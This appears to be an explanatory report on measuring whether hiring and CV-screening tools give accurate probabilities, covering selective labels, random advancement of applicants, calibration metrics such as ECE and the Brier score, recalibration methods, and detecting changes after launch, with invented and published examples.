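Supervisor ratings come from people who have seen the work, but few ratings are available. Of the nearly 49,000 applications the company received in 2016 and 2017, only 296 led to a performance rating in the data. The ratings ran from 1 to 3 and 13% of workers got the top mark, so they do little to distinguish one employee from another. Li and colleagues add that managers' biases can affect ratings as well as hiring decisions.

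Measured output depends less on opinion, but someone must choose what to count. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) reports an experiment on hiring software engineers and measures their productivity by the lines of code they added and deleted each day. Cowgill included deletions because a very good programmer may write fewer lines. The company did not reward staff based on these counts, partly because that would have encouraged deliberately inefficient code.

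Retention is easy to record but hard to interpret, since a person may leave because the job went badly or because a competitor offered more money. A tool calibrated to one-year retention could give its highest probabilities to people with few other job options, whether or not they are good at the work.

### Predicting recruiters instead of performance

Suppose 100 applicants have a referral from an employee and 100 do not, and 20 people in each group would do the job well. Recruiters invited 60 of the applicants with a referral and 10 of those without. A tool trained on these invitations will learn to score the two groups at 60% and 10%. Those scores match the invitation rates, so the tool passes a calibration test against invitations, but an applicant from either group has a 20% chance of doing the job well.

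Li and colleagues trained a model of this kind to represent the recruiters' preferences by predicting which applicants would get an interview. Its AUC was 0.77. But among interviewed applicants, those the model rated highly were no more likely to be hired, and perhaps slightly less likely. Among 180 employees with a performance rating, those it scored highly were less likely to have the top rating.

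The last result shows that a model can predict recruiters' decisions well without any sign that it predicts performance. It does not prove that recruiters prefer worse workers. Applicants who looked unpromising on paper but were still hired probably had strengths missing from the model's data, so the low scorers among employees are not typical of low scorers in general.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to tests that treat a language model as accurate when it agrees with human ratings or past hiring decisions, since those may have been wrong or biased.

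### Validity coefficients and range restriction

Psychologists who study hiring usually report a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between people's scores and a measure of their later performance. A value of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the correlation between the stated probabilities and success in the invented pool is 0.47.

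A real employer could calculate the correlation only among the people it hires. If it hired the 350 applicants with a stated probability of 50% or more, the figure would be 0.38. The tool would be the same, but the hired people's scores are closer together than the applicants' scores, and the narrower range weakens the correlation. Psychologists call this range restriction and often correct for it with a formula:

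corrected correlation = r × U ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired. U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the hired people's scores, so it measures how much more spread out the applicants' scores are. In the invented pool U is 1.64, so the formula turns 0.38 into 0.56, which is higher than the true correlation among all applicants, 0.47. The formula assumes that success rises with the score at the same rate along the whole scale, but in this pool it rises faster at the top, where the employer hired.

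A dispute over such corrections has changed the standing of well-known selection methods. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined earlier reviews that had pooled many studies and concluded that selection procedures remain useful but that their relationships with performance are "considerably lower than previously thought". Tests of general mental ability lost the most prominence. Berry, Lievens and colleagues say in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* that inappropriate corrections had led researchers to overestimate these tests' validity considerably. Structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor of job performance, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, published by SIOP, the professional society for psychologists in this field.

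The disagreement concerns two kinds of study. In a predictive study, researchers score applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, they score current employees. Sackett's team argues in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that a correction derived from predictive studies may not suit concurrent ones. Current employees may have been hired by some other method, in which case their scores on a new test could vary almost as much as applicants' scores.

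Ones and Viswesvaran object, in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, that employers often run concurrent studies on tests they already use. Current employees were then hired partly on their test scores, which narrows the range of those scores. They say that many concurrent studies show this narrowing and that Sackett's team did not consult the evidence. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, also challenge the case against correcting for range restriction. Sackett's team agrees with correcting when researchers have the information to estimate the degree of restriction, so much of the dispute is about what to assume when they lack it.

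An employer with a scoring tool can avoid that part of the dispute. The tool scores every applicant, so the employer can calculate U from its own records instead of taking a figure from other studies.

### The highest probability a score can justify

A validity coefficient limits how confident a calibrated tool can be. Suppose that scores and performance are bivariate normal, meaning that together they follow the standard two-variable bell curve, with correlation r. Applicants whose scores are z standard deviations above the mean will perform, on average, r × z standard deviations above the mean. Individuals vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which gives:

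chance of above-average performance = Φ(r × z ÷ √(1 − r²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a correlation of 0.4, an applicant who scores two standard deviations above the mean has an expected performance 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and individual performance varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.92. Dividing 0.8 by 0.92 gives 0.87, and Φ(0.87) is about 0.81, so this applicant has about an 81% chance of performing above the mean. For an applicant who scores one standard deviation above the mean, the chance is about 67%.

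| Correlation | Chance of above-average performance, score 1 SD above mean | Same, score 2 SDs above mean | Score needed for a 97% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 58% | 66% | 9.2 SDs above mean |
| 0.3 | 62% | 74% | 6.0 SDs above mean |
| 0.4 | 67% | 81% | 4.3 SDs above mean |
| 0.5 | 72% | 88% | 3.3 SDs above mean |
| 0.6 | 77% | 93% | 2.5 SDs above mean |

If a tool's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with job performance, only about one applicant in 120,000 scores high enough to justify a 97% chance of above-average performance. A tool with this validity that often gives applicants a 97% chance is overconfident. An employer can work this out from the supplier's validity figure before hiring anybody.

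How high a confidence score can reasonably be depends on how many applicants meet the standard. If 90% of applicants could do the job adequately, a score of 97% would be reasonable for many of them, even with a weak tool. If only a fifth meet the standard, as in the invented pool, and the tool's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with job performance, an applicant rated two standard deviations above the mean has just a 48% chance of meeting it.

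The chance also depends on which corrections went into the coefficient. If the correlation among the people hired is 0.30 and their scores are as spread out as the applicants', no correction is needed, and the chance for an applicant who scores two standard deviations above the mean is 74%. If the applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, the corrected correlation is 0.43 and the chance is 83%.

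Sackett and colleagues report operational validity, which also corrects for unreliable measures of performance. Two supervisors often rate the same employee differently, which lowers the correlation between their ratings and any score. The correction divides this correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.6, a correlation of 0.31 with the ratings becomes 0.40 with true performance. An applicant who scores two standard deviations above the mean would then have an 81% chance of performing above average, but only about a 74% chance of being rated above average. An employer that tests its tool against ratings should expect the 74% figure.

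### Why outcomes of hired people mislead

If the invented employer hires everyone with a stated probability of 50% or more, 145 of the 350 people hired succeed, or 41%. That is about twice the 20% base rate for the whole pool. The AUC is 0.70 among these employees and 0.80 among all applicants. Yet the success rates within the three hired groups are still right, at 25%, 50% and 75%. The employer can therefore still check calibration above the cutoff when the score alone decides who gets the job.

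The data become more misleading when recruiters make exceptions. Suppose a recruiter also picks 20 of the 400 applicants in the 10% group after phoning some of them, and 8 of the 20 succeed. The recorded success rate for this group is then 40%, but the true rate is 5%, because only 12 of the other 380 applicants would have succeeded. A supplier that used these records to correct the tool would raise the group's figure from 10% to 40%, when it should lower the figure to 5%.

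Some developers fill the gap by counting every rejected applicant as a failure. That would give this group 8 successes in 400, or 2%, which is too low. Li and colleagues say this is a common way to train screening software, but they don't use it because it treats the recruiter's decision as evidence that the decision was correct.

### Advancing some applicants at random

The most reliable remedy is a lottery that advances some low-scored applicants. Suppose the outcome is passing an interview and the numbers in the invented pool stay the same. The employer interviews all 350 applicants at or above the cutoff of 50%, and one in five of the other 650, chosen at random. On average, 11 of the 130 applicants chosen by lottery pass. Each of the 130 represents five of the 650, so the employer multiplies 11 by five and estimates that 55 of the 650 would have passed. Adding the 145 passes from the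 higher-scored group gives 200 in 1,000, the correct base rate.

A lottery requires no assumption about how recruiters think, because chance alone decides which low-scored applicants go forward. However, it needs enough people to give a precise estimate. With 11 passes in 130 interviews, the pass rate among low-scored applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The lottery also shows only what happens at the next stage, so the employer would have to hire some low-scored applicants to learn how they perform in the job.

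Cowgill used a lottery to test whether recruiters were rejecting good candidates. A large company had trained software on several years of CVs to predict who would get an offer for a software engineering job. Over about a year, the software scored roughly 40,000 applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The lottery gave half of these 800 an automatic interview and sent the other half to the recruiters as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment or how any candidate had reached them.

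Recruiters working alone interviewed about half of the marked applicants, and about 20% withdrew. The automatic interviews therefore added the remaining 30%, whom the software had approved and the recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill estimated their pass rate by comparing the two halves:

pass rate of added candidates = difference in passes ÷ difference in interviews

The result was 37%. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the software and the recruiters had approved, and they accepted about 87% of the offers they received. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on the code measures.

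The figures imply about 120 extra interviews and 44 passes, which is a good result. However, the 2020 draft is unfinished. It leaves some comparisons blank and gives the improvement in offer acceptance as 18% in one place and about 15% in another. The lottery also covered only applicants whom the software scored high. It revealed recruiters' mistakes, but to find the software's mistakes, an employer has to randomise among applicants whom the software scored low.

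### Weighting without a lottery

An employer that has never run a lottery may still have useful records, because recruiters do not treat similar applicants identically. Inverse-probability weighting uses this variation. The employer estimates each applicant's chance of getting an interview and gives more weight to people who got one against the odds:

estimated success rate = sum over interviewed people of (outcome ÷ chance of interview) ÷ number of applicants

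The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Someone who had a 5% chance of an interview counts as 20 people, so a few unlikely interviewees can dominate the result. In the lottery above, the employer set the chances and knew them exactly. When recruiters choose whom to interview, the employer has to estimate the chances, which adds two assumptions. The first is that every kind of applicant has some chance of an interview. The second is that recruiters don't choose between applicants with the same recorded facts using anything else that predicts success. The recruiter who phoned applicants in the 10% group breaks the second assumption.

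Li and colleagues used weighting to compare recruiters with two algorithms. They trained both on applicants from 2016 and 2017 who had got an interview, and applied them to 39,947 later applications. The conventional algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty:

exploring score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

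Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 30% with an uncertainty of 3 points, and another has 20% with an uncertainty of 10 points. The second gets the higher exploring score, 40% to 36%, because the algorithm has data on few people like her and could learn more from her interview.

Both algorithms had to choose as many people as the recruiters did. Of the recruiters' choices, 10% were hired, compared with weighted estimates of 32% for the conventional algorithm's choices and 27% for the exploring algorithm's. But the algorithms chose very different people. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the recruiters' choices, 4.2% of the conventional algorithm's and 24.3% of the exploring algorithm's.

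The weighting assumptions are fairly plausible here. Recruiters never met the applicants, and the company's software reduced each application to a standard set of facts, most of which the researchers could also see. Everyone the algorithms chose had some estimated chance of the recruiters choosing them for an interview. But this was a calculation on old records, so neither algorithm affected who got an interview.

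The old records also limited what the algorithms could learn. If the exploring algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews but recruiters had interviewed only five, it could learn only from those five. If the five were unusually good in ways the data did not record, the algorithm would overrate theatre graduates.

### Comparing lenient and strict recruiters

Some recruiters approve more applicants than others, so if the employer assigns applications at random, chance partly determines who gets an interview. Suppose a strict recruiter interviews 200 of 1,000 applicants and 60 pass, while a lenient one interviews 300 of a similar 1,000 and 70 pass. The extra 100 interviews produced 10 more passes, so about 10% of the applicants on whom the two recruiters differ would pass.

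The method assumes that recruiters affect the outcome only by granting or refusing the interview, and that the lenient recruiter would approve everyone the strict one approves. If the two prefer different applicants, subtracting one recruiter's approved group from the other's gives a meaningless figure. The method also provides no information about applicants whom every recruiter rejects.

Li and colleagues' data included 54 recruiters who had each assessed more than 50 applications. After adjusting for job type and location, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency approved 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Leniency was unrelated to applicants' recorded characteristics, as expected if applications were randomly assigned to recruiters.

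The researchers used these differences to test the second weighting assumption. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. They did not, which supports the weighted estimates.

The researchers then looked at applicants who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter had assessed them. The company hired 8.5% of those in the upper half of the conventional algorithm's scores and 5.6% of those in the lower half. For the exploring algorithm, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%. Both gaps favour the algorithms but are small compared with their margins of error. This is much weaker evidence than the threefold improvement in the weighted estimates, though it concerns only borderline applicants.

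### Setting bounds and following rejected applicants

An employer that cannot defend any of these assumptions can still calculate limits on the base rate. In the invented pool, it observes 145 successes among the 350 people it hires. The base rate must therefore lie between 14.5%, if none of the other 650 would have succeeded, and 79.5%, if all of them would have. That range is too wide to be useful.

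The employer can narrow the range for the base rate by making the modest assumption that no rejected group would have done better than the lowest-scoring group it hired. At most 25% of the 650 rejected applicants would then have succeeded, which would put the base rate between 14.5% and 31%. Under this assumption, the employer can tell that the tool's average prediction of 34% is too high, but not whether the 10% label is right, because the success rate in the group with that label could be anything from 0% to 25%.

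Researchers can also follow rejected applicants into other jobs. *A Brave New World of Hiring* reports a field experiment in which an AI assessment predicted applicants' later employment substantially better than recruiters did. However, later employment depends partly on other employers' hiring decisions, and it does not show how anyone would have performed at the first employer.

### Is random advancement unfair or too costly?

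Cowgill notes that some people regard deliberate randomisation by algorithms as taboo or unethical. An applicant may reasonably resent losing an interview by chance to someone with a lower score. Interviews also take skilled employees away from their work. In the invented pool, it takes about 12 lottery interviews to find one applicant who passes, compared with 2.4 interviews above the cutoff, and most of the low-scored applicants the lottery selects spend time on an interview they will fail.

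The employer can answer the complaint about lost places by adding interviews instead of reallocating them. Cowgill's lottery guaranteed some applicants an interview without taking one from anyone else, and the company set the 10% threshold partly so that its interviewers could handle the extra work. The employer can also concentrate on applicants about whom the tool is uncertain, as the exploring algorithm does. Li and colleagues estimated a hiring rate of 27% with exploring and 32% without it, but the two algorithms were about equal by the end of the period. Both approaches are harder to justify when the outcome is job performance, because hiring someone who is likely to fail harms the employer and the person hired far more than an extra interview does.

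An applicant's chances also depend on which recruiter happens to open the file. Cowgill argues that this inconsistency is useful because it lets a few unconventional candidates through, and software can then learn that such candidates can succeed. He reports that the gains in his experiment came mainly from these candidates, but the section of his draft on the role of inconsistency has a heading and no text. If he is right, an employer that replaces its recruiters with one consistent tool will lose the accidental variation that could have revealed the tool's mistakes, and will have to introduce variation deliberately.

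## Measuring calibration and correcting it

To measure calibration, an employer needs the probability that the tool gave each applicant and a record of whether that applicant later succeeded. The work then goes in this order:

1. Group the applicants by stated probability and compare each group's figure with its success rate.
2. Summarise the gaps in a few numbers.
3. Work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.
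4. Fit a correction.
5. Test the correction on applicants whose outcomes did not help to fit it.
6. Check again when the tool, the job or the applicants change.

The employer should store each score on the day the tool produces it, since an updated tool may score the same CV differently. The employer also has to allow for selective labels, for example by giving extra weight to people who got through by lottery. The invented pool doesn't have that problem because its table gives everyone's outcome.

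### The reliability table and expected calibration error

A reliability table compares the stated probability with the success rate in each group. The last column here multiplies the gap between the two by the group's share of the pool.

| Stated probability | Applicants | Success rate | Gap | Share of pool × gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 400 | 5% | 5 points | 0.020 |
| 30% | 250 | 14% | 16 points | 0.040 |
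| 50% | 180 | 25% | 25 points | 0.045 |
| 70% | 110 | 50% | 20 points | 0.022 |
| 90% | 60 | 75% | 15 points | 0.009 |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | | 0.136 |

The total of the last column is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of applicants × size of gap)

An ECE of 0.136 means that the stated probability is off by 13.6 points for the average applicant. ECE doesn't show the direction of each gap, so the employer still needs the table to see that this tool's figures are all too high. It also doesn't measure how well the scores separate applicants, so a tool that gave everyone 20% would have a perfect ECE of 0.

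### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, reflects both properties. An applicant with a stated probability of 70% adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if she succeeds and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if she fails. The 70% group has 55 successes and 55 failures, which add 31.9. The total for all five groups is 146.0, and dividing by 1,000 applicants gives a Brier score of 0.146.

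Giving everyone 20% would score 0.160. The tool is therefore only slightly better than a tool with no information, even though its AUC is 0.80. Splitting the Brier score into three parts explains why:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration term

0.146 = 0.160 − 0.038 + 0.024

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8, and no tool can change it. Resolution is the average squared distance between the groups' success rates and the base rate, so it is higher when a tool finds groups that really differ. The calibration term is the average squared gap between the stated and observed rates. In the invented pool, miscalibration cancels nearly two thirds of the benefit of resolution.

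The Brier score splits exactly here because everyone in a group has the same stated probability. If a tool gives figures such as 61.3%, the employer has to group similar scores. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the split then holds exactly only for the grouped scores, because grouping discards the differences within each group. Leaving the scores ungrouped doesn't solve this, because if every applicant has a different score, each one is a group with a success rate of 0% or 100%, and the calibration term equals the whole Brier score.

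Brier scores from different applicant pools are also hard to compare, because the uncertainty component of the score depends on the base rate. If 5% of applicants succeed, a tool that gives every applicant a 5% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.048. A tool advertised with a score of 0.05 may do no better than that.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Two more numbers describe the kind of miscalibration. The employer fits a logistic regression with the outcome on one side and the log-odds of the stated probability on the other:

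log-odds of success = intercept + slope × log-odds of stated probability

A perfectly calibrated tool has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. *Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), explains that a negative intercept indicates overestimation. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.63, for example, a stated 90% would correspond to an actual 80%, and a stated 10% to an actual 20%. Such slopes are typical of overfitting, where a model has learned random details of its training data.

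The invented tool has an intercept of −0.96 and a slope of 0.95. The slope's 95% confidence interval, 0.80 to 1.10, includes 1, so the spread of the scores may be about right. The intercept means the stated odds are about 2.6 times too high, close to the factor of 2.7 that a fall in the base rate from 40% to 20% would produce. An intercept far from 0 with a slope near 1 is therefore a reason to suspect a change in the applicant pool before a fault in how the tool scores CVs.

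A model's calibration intercept and slope can both be off. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blocked heart arteries, which researchers developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In the Innsbruck test, the model had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Re-estimating its weights improved the calibration.

A tool with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 can still be miscalibrated, with scores that are too high in some ranges and too low in others. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which suppliers may quote because it produces a single P value. That value doesn't indicate the type or size of the miscalibration, and the test often misses miscalibration in small samples.

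### Grouping can hide errors or invent them

Suppose 100 applicants have a stated 60% probability of success and 40 of them succeed, while another 100 have a stated probability of 80% and all of them succeed. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20 if the two sets are treated as separate groups. If they are combined into one group, the average stated probability and the success rate are both 70%, so the ECE is 0.

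Very small groups cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives ten people a score of 50%, their actual success rate will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average, by chance alone. An employer that used only groups like this would measure an ECE of about 0.12 for that tool, nearly as high as the invented tool's 0.136. An ECE therefore means little without the number of groups and the number of people in each.

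Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, criticises reliability diagrams, the graphs of these tables, for being unstable under arbitrary choices about grouping. The proposed alternative uses the data to set the groups. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbours wherever the success rate would otherwise fall as the score rises, so the resulting curve never goes down. A follow-up, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), notes that each flat stretch of the curve can be read as an ordinary group with its own success rate. The method removes the arbitrary choice of groups, but chance still affects the results.

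### Confidence intervals for small groups

The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with an observed one. For a share *p* of *n* people and a 95% interval:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In the 90% group, 45 of 60 applicants succeed. The middle of the interval is (0.75 + 0.032) ÷ 1.064 = 0.735, and the distance to each limit is 0.114 ÷ 1.064 = 0.107. The interval therefore runs from 63% to 84%. It excludes 90%, so the employer can conclude that the stated figure is too high.

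If 6 of 8 succeed, the rate is also 75%. The middle is (0.75 + 0.240) ÷ 1.480 = 0.669, the distance is 0.384 ÷ 1.480 = 0.260, and the interval runs from 41% to 93%, so the true rate could be the tool's 90% or as low as 50%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would give an upper limit of 105%, so the Wilson version is better for small groups. A good reliability diagram shows the interval and the number of people beside each point, as *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification* does for a small medical sample.

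Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated how small samples affect a whole calibration curve. They took a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate, assumed its probabilities were exactly right, and generated 100 samples of 100 patients each. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30%, and at a predicted risk of 90%, from about 60% to 100%. An employer with one sample of that size would see only one curve and might mistake its random variation for faults in the tool.

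Medical researchers often use rules of thumb for sample size. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. In hiring, an event would be a successful hire. For a full calibration curve, the usual advice is 200 events and 200 non-events. Riley and colleagues accept these numbers only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the scores are spread. The invented pool, with 200 successes and 800 failures, just meets the rule for a full curve.

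### What 30 hires a year can establish

Suppose the invented employer hires 30 people a year, 15 from the 50% group, 10 from the 70% group and 5 from the 90% group. The expected number of successes is 19, or 63%, using the stated probabilities, but 12 or 13 using the true rates.

If 12 succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 25% to 58%, and the employer can say the tool is too optimistic about the people the employer hires. If 14 succeed, the interval just reaches 64%, and the employer can't tell whether the tool is too optimistic. So one year may be enough to reveal a large error in the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate 10 points below the stated one, the employer would need about 190 hires, which would take more than six years.

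Estimates for single groups are much less certain. If 4 of the 5 people hired from the 90% group succeed, the group's true success rate could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. A full calibration curve needs 200 successes and 200 failures, which would take about 480 hires, or 16 years, and the supplier would have replaced the tool long before then.

Such an employer could measure calibration against an earlier outcome, such as passing the interview, for which it has hundreds of results a year, as long as it names that outcome whenever it reports the calibration.

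Confidence scores for interview summaries are easier to check than those for predictions of job performance. If a tool gives 90% confidence that a point in a summary is accurate, the employer can compare 200 such points with the recordings within days, without waiting for a new employee's first review. The check can also include rejected candidates, because their interviews were recorded too.

### Correcting the score

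The simplest recalibration replaces each stated figure with its observed rate. In the invented pool, this reduces the calibration term to zero and the Brier score to 0.160 − 0.038 = 0.122 without changing the order of the applicants.

Correcting the scores can still change decisions. At a cutoff of 50%, the correction reduces the number of applicants who go through from 350 to 170. Van Calster and colleagues give a real example from British medicine, where two models for predicting heart disease had almost the same AUC, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, the first selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the second selected 206.

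Replacing confidence scores one by one works only if the tool uses a few fixed scores and the employer has many outcomes for each. Three common methods instead fit a smoother or more flexible rule.

**Platt scaling** passes the score through a logistic curve with two fitted numbers:

corrected log-odds = a + b × score

If the score is the log-odds of a stated probability, *a* and *b* are the calibration intercept and slope. In the invented pool, a stated 70% has log-odds of 0.85, so the corrected log-odds are −0.96 + 0.95 × 0.85 = −0.16, which converts to 46%. The method assumes the distortion follows this curve. Because it fits only two numbers, 100 successes and 100 failures are a reasonable starting point. However, statisticians proposed that rule for testing models, and correcting a model may require more of both.

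**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the success rate never falls as the score rises. It uses the same merging as Jordan's diagram. Suppose 6 of 10 people succeed in one group (60%) and 4 of 8 in the next group up (50%). The method merges the groups and gives all 18 people a score of 10 ÷ 18, or 56%. It can correct distortions of almost any shape, but it also fits chance variation, so it is best suited to employers with a thousand or more outcomes. Merging also gives some applicants the same score when their original scores differed.

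**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one fitted number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes it away from 50%. Engineers use the method for neural networks whose probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%. It needs the least data because it fits only one number. But it always leaves 50% at 50%, so it cannot correct a tool whose probabilities are all too high.

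This table applies each method to the invented pool, choosing the fitted numbers by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical procedure.

| Stated probability | Success rate | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| 30% | 14% | 15% | 14% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 93% |
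| Brier score | | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.145 |

Temperature scaling worsens calibration for the top two groups. The 400 applicants scored at 10% outweigh the others in the fit, and temperature scaling can lower their scores only with a temperature of about 0.85, which also raises scores already above 50%.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression also work on suitability scores that aren't probabilities, such as a match score from 0 to 5 or a cosine similarity. An employer with enough data on outcomes can therefore convert a supplier's scores into probabilities, even if the supplier won't explain how it calculates them.

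An employer with 30 hires a year has too few to fit any of these curves to its hires alone. Van Calster and colleagues suggest that updating may start with the intercept; changing it shifts every log-odds by the same amount. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* describes this kind of correction after researchers applied a model to children at two Kenyan hospitals. With 30 hires, even the intercept is so uncertain that the corrected odds could be about double or half what they should be.

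### Fitting and testing on separate data

If an employer lowers a confidence score from 90% to 75% because 6 of the 8 people with that score succeeded, and tests the new figure on the same 8 people, the calibration will look perfect. But the true success rate could be 41% or 93%. Any correction that copies observed rates will pass a test on the data it came from, so a supplier's report of near-zero calibration error is no evidence that the scores will be accurate for new candidates if the supplier corrected and tested them on the same data.

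In the invented pool, fitting to too little data loses about a third of the improvement from copying the rates. Copying them lowers the Brier score by 0.024 if the employer knows them exactly. If it estimates them from a tenth as many people, with 40 in the lowest group and only 6 in the highest, errors in the estimates add about 0.008 on average when it scores new applicants.

The employer therefore needs three sets of people: those whose records trained the tool, those used to fit the correction, and those used to test the correction. The training and fitting sets must differ because a tool usually looks better calibrated on its own training data than on new applicants, so a correction fitted to that data would be too mild. The best test uses people who applied after everyone in the other two sets, because the employer will also use the correction on later applicants.

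When outcomes are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The employer divides its records into five parts, fits the correction on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. It then fits the final correction on all five parts. If one person applied several times, all of that person's applications should go in the same part.

### Adjusting for a different base rate

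Sometimes an employer knows that a smaller or larger share of applicants will succeed but has no individual outcomes yet. It can adjust the scores with a calculation in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of new base rate ÷ odds of old base rate)

Suppose a developer fitted a tool on candidates with a 31.1% pass rate, and an employer uses it on candidates with an 11.8% pass rate (both rates come from Sood's RecruitBench). The odds of passing are 0.311 ÷ 0.689 = 0.451 in the developer's group and 0.118 ÷ 0.882 = 0.134 in the employer's, and the second is 0.296 times the first. A score of 50% has odds of 1, so multiplying by 0.296 gives new odds of 0.296, which is a probability of 0.296 ÷ 1.296, or about 23%.

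In a pool where 52.7% of candidates pass, the base-rate odds are 1.114, or 2.47 times the original odds. The same score then corresponds to a probability of 2.47 ÷ 3.47, or about 71%. The same stated score can therefore indicate a weak candidate in one pool and a strong one in another.

The calculation is right only if the pools differ only in their base rates. People who pass must have the same spread of scores in both pools, and so must people who fail. Suppose an advertisement brings 500 unqualified people into the invented pool, all of whom score 10% and would fail. The base rate drops from 20% to 13%, and the formula lowers the 50% group's corrected figure from 25% to 17%. But a quarter of that group would still succeed, because nobody new has joined it. The formula is wrong because the added people all score 10%, whereas some of the original people who would fail scored higher.

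An employer can check for this problem before any outcomes are known. If only the base rate had fallen, the share of applicants in the high-scoring groups would shrink and the share in the low-scoring groups would grow, by amounts the employer can calculate. In the example, the number of people with high scores hasn't changed, and the whole increase is in the lowest group.

### Pooling several jobs

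An employer that fills 40 kinds of job may have only a few outcomes for each, so 40 separate corrections would mostly fit random variation. Using one correction for all of them provides plenty of data but ignores real differences between jobs. If half of the employer's candidates are in the 11.8% pool above and half are in the 52.7% pool, the figures may look well calibrated overall but be far too high for one job and too low for the other.

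Shrinkage is a compromise that pulls each job's success rate towards the overall rate, and pulls harder when the job has few outcomes:

shrunk rate = (successes in job + k × overall rate) ÷ (people in job + k)

The number *k* works like a supply of imaginary people who succeed at the overall rate. It depends on how much the jobs' true rates vary:

k = overall rate × (1 − overall rate) ÷ variance of true rates − 1

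Suppose applicants in one score group succeed 50% of the time across all jobs, and the true rates of individual jobs have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then k = 0.25 ÷ 0.01 − 1 = 24. The estimated success rate is (6 + 12) ÷ (8 + 24) = 56% for a job with 6 successes among 8 people, and (45 + 12) ÷ (60 + 24) = 68% for a job with 45 among 60. Both jobs had an observed rate of 75%, but the estimate for the larger group stays closer to that rate.

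The employer has to estimate how much the true rates vary between jobs, and the observed rates exaggerate that variation. If 40 jobs each had eight hires and a true rate of 50%, their observed rates would still have a standard deviation of about 18 points by chance. Statistical software can separate this chance variation from real differences. It can also fit the calibration curve this way, with one slope for all jobs and an intercept for each job that is shrunk toward the average.

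Pooling data across jobs only makes sense when their outcomes are comparable. "Passed probation" may mean about the same thing for a payroll clerk and an accounts clerk, but it means something different for sales staff who must meet a monthly target. Correcting scores separately for each demographic group also raises legal and fairness questions.

### Detecting a change after launch

A correction applies to one version of a tool, one outcome and one kind of applicant. A supplier can change the version overnight by switching to a newer language model or rewriting a prompt. Employers can ask for notice of such changes in the contract. They can also detect changes themselves by keeping a few hundred old applications and rescoring them every month. Because the applications stay the same, different scores mean that the tool has changed. If the employer knows the outcomes for those applicants,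 it can refit the correction straight away, as long as the supplier did not train the new version on the same records.

An employer that changes its job criteria may forget that its correction depends on them. If it raises the performance standard, some people who counted as successes last year would count as failures now. It can reclassify its past hires under the new standard if it stored their original ratings, but if it recorded only "success" or "failure", it has to start collecting data again.

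Changes among applicants are harder to spot. In the invented pool of 1,000 people, 35% score 50% or more, and that share would vary by only about three points either way by chance in another pool of the same size. If the share rises to 42% while the stored applications keep their old scores, the applicants or the way they write must have changed. The employer then has a reason to interview a random sample of the new applicants to find out whether they are better or only look better.

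Answering that question from outcomes takes a long time. Under the corrected probabilities, the employer expects 12.5 successes among its 30 hires, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Only a result below 8 or above 17 would stand out clearly. If the true success rate fell by a fifth, to about 10 in 30, a single year's results would probably not show it.

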